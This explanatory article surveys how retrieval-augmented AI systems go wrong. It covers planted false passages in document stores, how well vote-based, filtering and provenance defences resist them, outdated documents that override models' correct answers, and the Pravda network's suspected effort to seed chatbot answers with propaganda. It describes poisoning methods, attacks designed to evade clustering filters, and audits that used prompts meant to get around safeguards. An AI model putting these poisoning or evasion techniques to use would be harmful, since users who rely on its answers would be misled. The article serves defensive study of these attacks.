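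GPT-5-mini can probably answer who won the most Gold Gloves without retrieved documents, which may have led to some correct answers despite the planted passage. It can't do this for a shop's return period, so the attack could well succeed more often on private documents. With a stronger model, the attack might succeed less often, and the gaps between designs might shrink. Korn tested only one model on one set of short factual questions and used the same model to grade the replies. Its grades agreed with human labels on 86.5% of a sample.

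The attacker in the study also doesn't adapt. Korn wrote each false passage once and used it against all four systems. Someone who knew the shop used a debate system could write a passage meant to change the other copies' answers, and someone facing the recursive design could target the programs it writes. Korn therefore treats his rates as lower bounds for an attacker who knows the design.

### A vote over ten passages

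Counting the answers would have given the correct one in the seven-to-one case. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence based on this idea, called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, which can be as small as one passage, and gets a separate answer from each group. It then combines the answers without showing the model the passages again. A forged page can therefore directly affect only its own group's answer, whereas in a debate, a copy of the model that has read the page can still change the other copies' answers.

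Let nine of the shop's ten passages say 30 days and the forged one 90. The vote is nine to one, and the forger can't improve on that by writing a better page, because any text he plants gets one vote. Xiang and colleagues turn this into a proof. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the attacker can plant at most k′ of them. The planted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so k − k′ genuine passages remain. If these give v₁ votes to the leading answer and v₂ to the runner-up, the attacker can at most raise the runner-up to v₂ + k′. The leading answer is certain to win when

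v₁ − v₂ > k′

If one of ten passages is forged and the nine genuine ones all support the same answer, that answer wins the vote because 9 − 0 > 1. It still wins with four forged passages, because 6 − 0 > 4. With five, the vote is tied five to five, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

Free text needs more care because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "30 days" and "you have 30 days". RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, discards those below a cut-off and asks the model to answer from the rest. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords an attacker could push above or below the cut-off, run the model on every combination and record the worst result.

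Where the certificate applies, no text in the planted passages can make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knows the model, the question and the defence. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certificate for 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no certificates. For questions without a certificate, there is no proof either way. In trials with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The proof assumes a limit on the number of planted passages, and Xiang and colleagues mainly study the case where one passage in ten is planted.

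The nine-to-one vote was also generous to the defence. A shop usually states its return period on one page. The other passages that the retriever finds will be about refunds, exchanges or opening hours, and the model, asked about each one separately, should reply that it doesn't know. Now the vote looks like this:

| Passages | What they support | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 genuine page | 30 days | 1 |
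| 1 forged page | 90 days | 1 |
| 8 other pages | Nothing | 0 |

The condition fails because 1 − 0 is not greater than 1, and a second forged page would give the attacker a majority. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that when false passages match or outnumber the useful ones, a person who had only those passages couldn't find the right answer either. The vote can also fail without an attacker. If nine old pages still list 14 days and only the new one lists 30, the customer gets the outdated answer of 14 days.

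Answering from each passage separately also works poorly for questions that link several facts, because no single passage contains the whole answer. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions. With a strict threshold, the attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly.

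### Filtering passages before the model reads them

Filters try to remove planted passages and leave the rest of the system alone. FilterRAG, described by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looks for passages crowded with words from the question and its answer, as planted ones tend to be. A small model first answers the question from each passage on its own. The filter then computes

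density = occurrences of words related to the question or that answer ÷ distinct words in the passage

and drops any passage that reaches a threshold, by default 0.2. Edemacu and colleagues point out that a high threshold lets planted passages in and a low one removes genuine text. The shop's own help page shows how easily the second can happen. Asked "How many days do I have to return goods?", the small model reads "Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery" and answers "30 days". Four of the nine words in that passage occur in the question or the answer. Its density is 0.44, and the filter would throw away the one page that has the right answer. The Wikipedia passages in these experiments are much longer, which keeps their density down.

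A variant, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a small classifier that uses several such measurements. Edemacu and colleagues trained it on planted texts that GPT-4o had written to resemble PoisonedRAG's, so its training covered one kind of attack.

TRIS combines three checks. The first re-embeds the top 50 passages with a second encoder, groups them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second removes passages whose openings nearly copy the question. The third has a model answer the question without any documents, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer unless they contain evidence of a legitimate update. By default, TRIS uses the third check only when the first two disagree.

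Munir and colleagues tested TRIS on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with GPT-3.5-turbo writing the answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA, and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy under attack rose from 13–33% to 58–76%. This was close to the accuracy without an attack, except on HotpotQA, where it was 16 points lower.

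An attacker who knows about the second check can reword the question instead of copying it. This barely lowers the passage's rank, and it raised the success rate on Natural Questions to 32%. Running the third check every time reduced the rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. That check relies on information already in the model. If the model has no information about the shop's return period, the check has nothing to compare the forged page with, and TRIS keeps passages it can't assess. The exception for legitimate updates also looks risky, because a CorruptRAG passage is little more than a claim that the facts have changed.

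### Planted passages that look unrelated

Clustering filters rely on planted passages resembling one another, which they usually do when one program has written them all to support one claim. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that uses dissimilar passages. They support the same wrong answer in different styles and with different reasons, while one casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer. The attacker plants five passages per question, and the system retrieves five. The table gives averages over three small open models on HotpotQA, for an attacker with no access to the retriever.

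| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG (clusters similar passages) | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG (clusters, then checks for conflicts) | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard (looks for odd text and very close matches to the question) | 6% | 64% |
| RobustRAG (keyword vote) | 68% | 70% |

The clustering filters still stop most attacks, but their near-perfect record against PoisonedRAG depended on the planted passages being similar to one another. Varying the passages gained the attacker almost nothing against RobustRAG, because the older attack already succeeded two times out of three. RobustRAG fails when planted passages take all five places, since no genuine passages are left to vote, and its certificate never covered that case. Chen and colleagues used only 100 questions from each of two sets, and the attack's gains were smaller on Natural Questions. Their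 attack also needs far more planted text than Korn's single passage. Even so, they conclude that looking for clusters of similar passages isn't enough.

A vote treats agreement among passages as evidence that an answer is true, while a similarity filter treats it as a sign of coordination. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. Their detector, TRACE, raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across the retrieved passages. Its false alarm rate was 13% on ordinary clean results and 39% on 17 clean sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. The second figure comes from a small sample, but five honest pages that all say 30 days and five forged pages that all say 90 can look the same to a program that reads only the text.

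### Counting authors instead of passages

The shop can use provenance to tell those two sets of pages apart. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on timestamps or search rank because attackers can manipulate them. They are right about any date written in the passage itself, but the shop's software can separately record which account uploaded a page and when. A forger can't change this record by rewriting the page.

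With that record, the shop can give each author one vote, so that five pages from one hijacked account count once. It can also accept return periods only from the policy team's page. This handles the case where voting fails, because one genuine page is enough if the system knows which page it is. Neither Korn nor *Divide and Doubt* tested such rules, so there are no success rates to compare with the others. The rules would still fail against someone who had taken over several accounts or the policy team's account, and a store filled from the web often has no reliable record of who wrote what.

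## Documents that were once correct: experiments with outdated evidence

A stale document, one that was once correct but is now out of date, can lead to a wrong answer without any attack. Suppose the shop's policy team wrote a page that gives the return period as 14 days, then a later page that changed it to 30. A record of who wrote each page can expose a forgery, but it doesn't help here because both pages are genuine.

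### How old text stays in a system

Most document stores hold copies, so when the shop edits a help page on its website, the assistant keeps answering from the old text until a program re-indexes the page.

Deletions are easier to miss than edits. A program that looks for new and changed files misses deleted ones, so their passages stay in the store unless the program also checks stored passages against a list of current files. Old passages can also remain when a document gets shorter. If the old returns policy filled ten passages and the new one fills eight, a program that overwrites passages by number leaves the old ninth and tenth in place.

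Caches add to the delay. A cache keeps the result of earlier work, such as the answer to a common question, so the system doesn't have to repeat it. Developers usually give each entry a time limit, after which the system discards it. In *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) describe these limits as the standard way to keep cached data reasonably fresh, but consider them impractical for applications that need very recent data. If the shop re-indexes every 30 days and caches answers for one day, a customer could read a return period that the shop dropped almost 31 days ago.

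Many organizations also keep old versions on purpose, for audits or legal disputes. *ContextNest* (2026), a proposal for controlling which documents agents can read, notes that a retriever that indexes everything in storage may return these versions alongside the current ones. Similarity scores barely distinguish old versions from current ones. In an example from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a policy changes from 30 days to 60, and a question about it is almost equally similar to both versions.

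### How much of an index is out of date

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how the delay before re-indexing affects a store. They were studying copies of web pages, but the mathematics is the same for help pages. Suppose that a page changes at random moments, at an average rate of λ changes per day. The probability that it hasn't changed t days after the last refresh is e^(−λt). If the index refreshes every T days, averaging this probability over the whole interval gives the freshness F, the share of copies that one can expect to match their sources at a random moment:

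F = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If the shop's pages change every 100 days on average and the index refreshes every 30 days, λT is 30/100 = 0.3, so

F = (1 − e^(−0.3)) / 0.3 = (1 − 0.741) / 0.3 ≈ 0.864

About 14% of the copies are therefore out of date at a random moment. Other intervals give:

| Refresh interval | Out of date on average | Out of date just before a refresh |
|---|---|---|
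| 1 day | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 days | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 30 days | 13.6% | 25.9% |
| 100 days | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Refreshing as often as the pages change still leaves more than a third of the copies out of date, because some pages change soon after a refresh.

The formula depends on changes being random. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked this by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the prediction. Cho and Garcia-Molina acknowledge that pages that change on a regular schedule may not fit the formula. If the shop revises all its prices on 1 January, the indexed copies of nearly all its price pages go out of date at once, but a developer who knows the date can re-index that night.

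F also measures only whether a copy matches its source, not whether its content is correct. Any difference counts, so if someone corrects a single comma on a page, the copy is out of date until the next refresh. If the help page itself is outdated, a copy that matches it counts as fresh even though its information is wrong.

When a developer can't refresh every page often, visiting all pages equally often gives higher freshness than visiting each in proportion to how often it changes. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved this, and the reason is that a page that changes nine times a day soon goes out of date again after each visit. Using their web data and an average of one refresh a month, they predicted a freshness of 12% for proportional visits, 57% for equal visits and 62% for the best possible schedule, which can involve never refreshing the pages that change fastest. But their calculation treats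 all pages as equally important. If a shop's customers mostly ask about today's prices, it shouldn't skip those pages, and it would do better to query the price table when a customer asks.

### What an outdated passage does to an answer

The formula predicts how many copies are out of date, but not how a model responds to them. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of that response, built from Wikipedia's revisions.

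Ouyang and colleagues compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found about 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. Simple rules removed spelling corrections and similar edits, and a small model trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled pairs filtered out most of the other changes that didn't alter a fact. This left 134,000 pairs, from which Llama 3.1 70B wrote questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. After further checks, the researchers had 96,124 questions and a store of 219,463 documents containing both current and past versions of the articles.

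One question is who currently holds the post of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The answer is Lord de Mauley in the June snapshot and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July one. Automatic generation also produced questions that hardly anyone would ask, such as which team Jamaica's footballers had played just before an editor updated their table of caps and goals.

Ouyang and colleagues tested systems on 10,000 of the questions. A keyword search returned the current document in its top five results 87.1% of the time and an outdated one 88.4% of the time, so it did not favour current text. The researchers then chose the passages themselves and gave them to three open models, along with the current date and the date of each document's last edit. Every prompt with passages also included two irrelevant ones. The researchers instructed the models to give an up-to-date answer in as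 few words as possible, or to reply "Unsure". The table shows how often the models gave a wrong answer.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| Current | 4.3% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Current and outdated | 14.6% | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| Outdated only | 81.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |

Ouyang and colleagues found that the models mostly replied that they were unsure when given no passages, but usually repeated the outdated answer when given only an outdated passage. Retrieving only an outdated passage was also worse than an unsuccessful search, because the models gave fewer wrong answers and expressed more uncertainty when search returned neither a current nor an outdated passage.

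The answer format may exaggerate the harm in the last row. A careful person who had only the June article might reply "Lord de Mauley, as of June", but a model told to use as few words as possible will probably leave out the date. The format matters less when the prompt also contains the current passage. In that case the models had the correct answer and the dates, yet one outdated passage still raised the share of wrong answers from 4–5% to 15–20%.

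The order of the passages also mattered, in opposite directions for different models. Ouyang and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones. When the prompt contained only the current and outdated passages, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84 with the current one first and 61 with it last, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8 with it first and 62 with it last. A developer who switches models therefore has to test the order again.

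### Correct answers that retrieval takes away

The models in HoH could rarely answer without a passage. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether an outdated document can also mislead a model that answers correctly without it.

They collected 317 reversals, cases in which official sources once supported one answer and now support another: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, ending four decades in which courts had deferred to federal agencies. Ahmed and colleagues call the loss of a correct answer "poisoning", although no attacker is involved, and define its rate as

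P = correct answers lost after the model receives the outdated document ÷ correct answers without retrieval

P excludes questions that the model gets wrong without retrieval, so it measures only harm that retrieval causes. Each "document" in these tests is a single line that gives a year and the recommendation from that time, without the explanations and exceptions in a real guideline.

The researchers varied two parts of the prompt. The line's heading was either neutral or described the text as the "most current" documentation, which was false. The prompt also either gave no instruction about the document or told the model to follow it over its prior knowledge. These are the rates for medical questions:

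| Heading and instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

A developer might well instruct a model to follow the document, because it could otherwise ignore the shop's policy in favour of something it learned in training. Here the instruction roughly doubled the harm. With a neutral heading, each model lost 19 more correct answers when the instruction was added, and recovered none.

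With the false heading and the instruction to follow the document, four Qwen and Llama models lost between 17% and 91% of their correct answers across the four subjects. The average loss was lowest on software questions. Larger models weren't consistently safer. In medicine, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct answers, compared with 66% for the 8B version.

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from April 2026, correctly answered 83 of the medical questions without retrieval, but with one outdated document it no longer answered 74 of those (89%) correctly. Ahmed and colleagues don't specify which instruction accompanied the document in this test, so the result may depend heavily on the prompt. The rate of loss was much lower in other subjects, though the samples were small. GPT-5.5 lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

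When the researchers instead gave six Qwen and Llama models the current medical recommendation, with the same instruction to follow it, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong on their own and kept all their correct ones. The models therefore tended to follow the document whether it was current or outdated. Because current documents fixed so many errors, telling a model to distrust documents would lose much of the benefit of retrieval.

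From these figures one can estimate how much outdated text a store can contain before retrieval does more harm than good. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the 87 medical questions by itself, or 95.4%. Assume that it would always answer correctly from a current document, as the smaller models almost did, and that it answers only the 9 remaining questions correctly from outdated ones. If a share s of the documents is outdated, its accuracy is

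(1 − s) × 1 + s × 9/87 ≈ 1 − 0.90s

This falls below 95.4% once s exceeds about 5%. At the 14% from the freshness example, accuracy would be 88%, so GPT-5.5 would do better with no documents. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered only 51 of the questions by itself and lost 39 of those answers, the same calculation gives a limit of about 48%. The more accurate a model is without documents, the less outdated text it takes for retrieval to lower its accuracy.

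This is a rough illustration, because every question in the set concerns advice that has been reversed, and most page edits don't reverse anything. It also doesn't apply to the shop's return period, because the model doesn't have a correct answer to begin with.

### The same text on two dates

Current and outdated documents contain different recommendations, so a model might favor one for reasons unrelated to its age. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 reversals for which official sources clearly showed when the old recommendation ended. They gave each model the same old evidence, question and two possible answers twice, once with a date in the prompt from before the change and once with a date from after it.

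A model that uses the dates correctly should choose the old answer the first time and the new answer the second time. The researchers measured this with the difference

G = rate of old answers while the evidence is valid − rate of old answers after it has expired

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

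| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched answers correctly in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt stated the expiry date in a table, both switched in all 50.

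The low scores for dates alone may reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning. A model can't tell from a 2023 page and a 2026 question whether the policy changed in between, unless it learned of the change in training. When the expiry date is stated, the model only has to compare two dates. The format also helps, because a model that rejects the old answer has only the new one left to choose. The shop's assistant would have no list of answers, so it would also need the new page.

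Ahmed and colleagues then examined how the two large models make this comparison internally, using up to 20 reversals for which the models had switched correctly. They copied the internal state at the question's date from the prompt where the evidence was valid into the prompt where it had expired. This moved the models' preference back towards the old answer by almost exactly as much as changing the date did. Copying the state at the document's own date had almost no effect. The researchers traced part of the effect to certain attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. The same heads contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a threshold, so the models seem to use a general mechanism for comparison. Because the test covered only cases where the models had behaved correctly, it doesn't explain why they fail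 in others.

Asking a model whether a document is out of date doesn't solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. It still lost 35 of 53 correct answers when a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated recommendations.

### Ranking newer documents higher

A developer can instead try to stop outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking formula that rewards newer documents:

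score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the index scores 0 and the newest scores 1. The replacement term is 1 if the text explicitly refers to one document replacing another, and 0 otherwise. For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones.

With correct dates, the formula lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the models still lost 53% to 61% of their correct answers. Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4.0-point reduction in poisoning to a slight increase. With false dates, the formula never selected the current document, so it did worse than ranking by similarity alone.

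The shop's pages show how this happens. Suppose that its index covers 2016 to 2026 and that none of these pages mentions a replacement:

| Page | Year | Similarity | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy: 30 days | 2025 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| Old returns policy: 14 days | 2023 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Christmas offer: 60 days for gifts | 2026 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Without the Christmas page, the formula ranks the 30-day policy first, correcting the mistake that similarity alone would make. Adding the Christmas page puts it first because it is the newest, although its offer doesn't cover an ordinary coat and the policy from 2025 still applies. A false date can also put the wrong page first, even when no page has been added. If someone moves the files to another server and the software records 2026 as the date of the old policy, that page's score rises to 1.00 and the customer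 gets the outdated answer of 14 days.

In HoH, Ouyang and colleagues added a time weighting to their search engine. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with the current document from 87% to 70%. Time weighting lowers the ranking of documents that have gone months without an edit, even if they are still correct. Two published methods that take time into account had the same problem at the passage level. One of them, MRAG, returned outdated passages in the top five for only 6% of questions, but it also reduced the share with current passages from 73% to 32%.

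Some questions are about an old version. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a developer asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. The page for version 16.20.2 correctly marks the function as deprecated in that version, but this is the wrong answer for 15.14.0. VersionRAG organizes documents by version and searches the relevant branch. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings*, VersionRAG answered 90% of the questions correctly on a test called VersionQA, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

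A ranking formula also can't promote a document that the first search missed. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a vulnerability in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The notice that disclosed the vulnerability closely matches the question. The patch note uses different words and doesn't reach the top five results, so the system replies that the vulnerability is unpatched. Drug recalls and court rulings can cause the same failure, because a recall notice may share little vocabulary with the approval it overrides.

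### Recording when a document applies

If the store linked the missing patch note to the notice it replaces, the system could fetch the note whenever it retrieved the notice, regardless of the wording.

The shop could record such a link for each policy, along with the dates on which the policy starts and ends. Before the model reads anything, ordinary software would keep only the passages for which

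start ≤ t < end

where t is the date that the question is about. This isn't always today's date. If the shop's terms at the time of purchase apply, a customer who bought a coat under the old policy needs the old page, and a rule that prefers the newest one would give her the wrong period. The application therefore has to find the purchase date, perhaps from the order table, or ask her for it.

The experiment with two dates suggests that showing the model the expiry date as well could help, at least if the model is large, but filtering doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Both methods need accurate records. When a policy starts, usually nobody knows when it will end, so whoever publishes the new version has to enter an end date for the old one. If only one paragraph of a handbook changes, the end date should apply only to that paragraph. The dates should come from the shop's publishing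 software, because an attacker can write a passage that falsely labels a correct fact as outdated.

### Removing old versions

For a store used only to answer questions about current policy, the simplest remedy is to move old versions from the index to a separate archive. In HoH, models gave far fewer wrong answers with no passage than with an outdated one, which suggests that removing old versions helps even before a replacement exists.

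Adding a correction but leaving the old text is less reliable than correcting the text itself. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a long text containing one outdated fact, along with a sentence correcting it. He used only questions that the model answered correctly from a fully corrected text and incorrectly from the outdated one. When a question required combining two facts, the model used the correction only about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time when the prompt contained 512 updates, only one of them relevant. On questions about a single fact, the best method reached about 80%.

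The wording of the correction made a large difference. The model used the correction 93% of the time when it named the exact question it answered. But the model also adopted a false answer 88% of the time when the sentence named the question, so this wording helps someone inserting false information almost as much as someone correcting a document. Shepard's main results come from one small model and invented texts, and a larger model might combine the facts better.

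Deleting the old returns page also doesn't remove copies of its text. The 14-day period may still appear in a leaflet, an email to a customer or a list of common questions that someone saved to the shared drive. None of these files has an end date or a link to the new policy, so the shop would have to search every stored document for the old period each time it changes.

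## Answers drawn from the open web: the Pravda network

The shop owns its files and can delete any that give an old return period, though searching them all is tedious. A chatbot that searches the web answers from pages that belong to other people. Its operator can refuse to use a page but can't correct it or take it down, and anyone can publish a new one within minutes.

The operator may also have less control over which pages the model reads. The chatbot turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list, and the model reads some of the pages on it. An attacker now needs a page that ranks high in the search results, rather than a document that scores high on similarity in a fixed store, and website owners have decades of practice at raising their rankings. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that sell generative engine optimization,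 a version of this practice for chatbot answers.

### A news network with almost no readers

The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites ("pravda" is Russian for "truth"). The sites produce no original reporting and instead republish items from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, described the network in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

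The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X averaged 23 followers. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project points out that the sites have no search function and that many scroll badly. It concluded that the network's intended readers are probably machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

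This is a reasonable guess, but low readership doesn't prove it. Cheap automated sites could also be meant to impress whoever pays for them, and Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A different Russian operation, the Social Design Agency, provides more direct evidence of intent. Its leaked documents include a plan for about 200,000 German web pages, with monthly edits meant partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The plan shows that some Russian propagandists want to influence chatbots, but not that the Pravda network was built for this or that the tactic works.

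### Training data or live search?

The network's propaganda can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. The developer may have trained the model on the network's pages, or the chatbot may find a page through live search and repeat its false claims. An operator can exclude a site from search immediately, but a false claim learned in training may persist until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

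A citation is good evidence that a chatbot used live search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, weeks before the audit came out, which left almost no time for the article to enter its training data. An answer that repeats a claim without a citation could have drawn on either search or training data. The model may also have simply accepted the premise of a question that asked why something happened.

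*These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports on an Estonian benchmark that tests models with web search switched off, so that they answer from their parameters alone. The questions are in English, Estonian and Russian. Six of the top ten models were Anthropic's Claude models. A poor score on such a test can't be attributed to the Pravda network in particular, because the network copies claims that also appear elsewhere. To show that grooming had worked, researchers would have to compare a model trained on the network's pages with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

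Developers can take precautions without settling the question. The training pipeline in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filters out domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network.

### One answer in three, or one in twenty

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim with three prompts. The "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, the "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and the "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact the false claim that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app in Ukraine when asked why he had done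 so.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
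| Wording of prompts | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral |
| False claim repeated with a caution | Counts as misinformation | Counts only if the answer confirms the claim |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

In the two studies in the last two rows, the chatbots linked to the network at fairly similar rates, but their rates of repetition differed almost sevenfold. Most of that gap therefore probably comes from how the researchers worded the questions and scored the answers, rather than from what the searches found.

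Unpublished figures reported by DW, the German broadcaster, give an idea of how much the wording matters. They put the share of wrong answers to neutral or leading prompts at around 16%. If the figure belongs to this audit, as seems likely, those 300 prompts produced about 48 of the 151 false answers. The other 103 must have come from the 150 malign prompts:

103 ÷ 150 ≈ 69%

The headline rate of one in three would then be an average of 16% for people who want information and 69% for people trying to extract a falsehood. Both are useful, but the 16% rate is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot about the news.

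The choice of subject matters as well. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search returns whatever else exists. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists the links that each question produced:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Links to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets have debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
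| Claims taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims matched to Pravda articles | 5 | 160 | 20 |

None of the chatbots cited the network when asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. When the researchers asked the same question about Armenia, which far fewer reliable outlets have written about, Microsoft's Copilot cited the network all eight times.

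The data void explanation fits the links better than it fits the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim used a Pravda link to support it. Google's Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 and never cited the network. It may have relied on other websites that carried the same claims, or it may have made the claims up. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely, because several chatbots made the same mistakes, but they say they can't rule it out. The 416 answers also cover only 13 questions, and Copilot alone accounts for 28 of the 34 links.

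Timing may also explain part of the gap. By the time Alyukov and colleagues ran their test, NewsGuard had published corrections of the claims they borrowed from it, so there was a little more reliable material online about those subjects. In November 2025, the Australian university UTS described an informal retest of two of the claims, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025).

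The two sides disagree less than it seems from their headlines. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, also describes in Lawfare how disinformation exploits data voids. People can target these voids deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does so, because it republishes popular and obscure stories alike. But a network that copies everything will fill some voids even if it isn't targeting them.

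### The tests of 2026

NewsGuard repeated the exercise with the US broadcaster NPR in July 2026, this time without malign prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how they asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant link on the first page uncritically repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did.

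The improvement since 2025 is hard to measure because the mix of prompts changed. But the oldest claim NPR used dated from December 2025, so the chatbots weren't just repeating corrections that had been online for years. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, a fair objection to any of these rates.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit, by contrast asked only about data voids. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), it tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

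Those figures include answers that attributed the claim to the Russian government and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all the answers, that is

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%  Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

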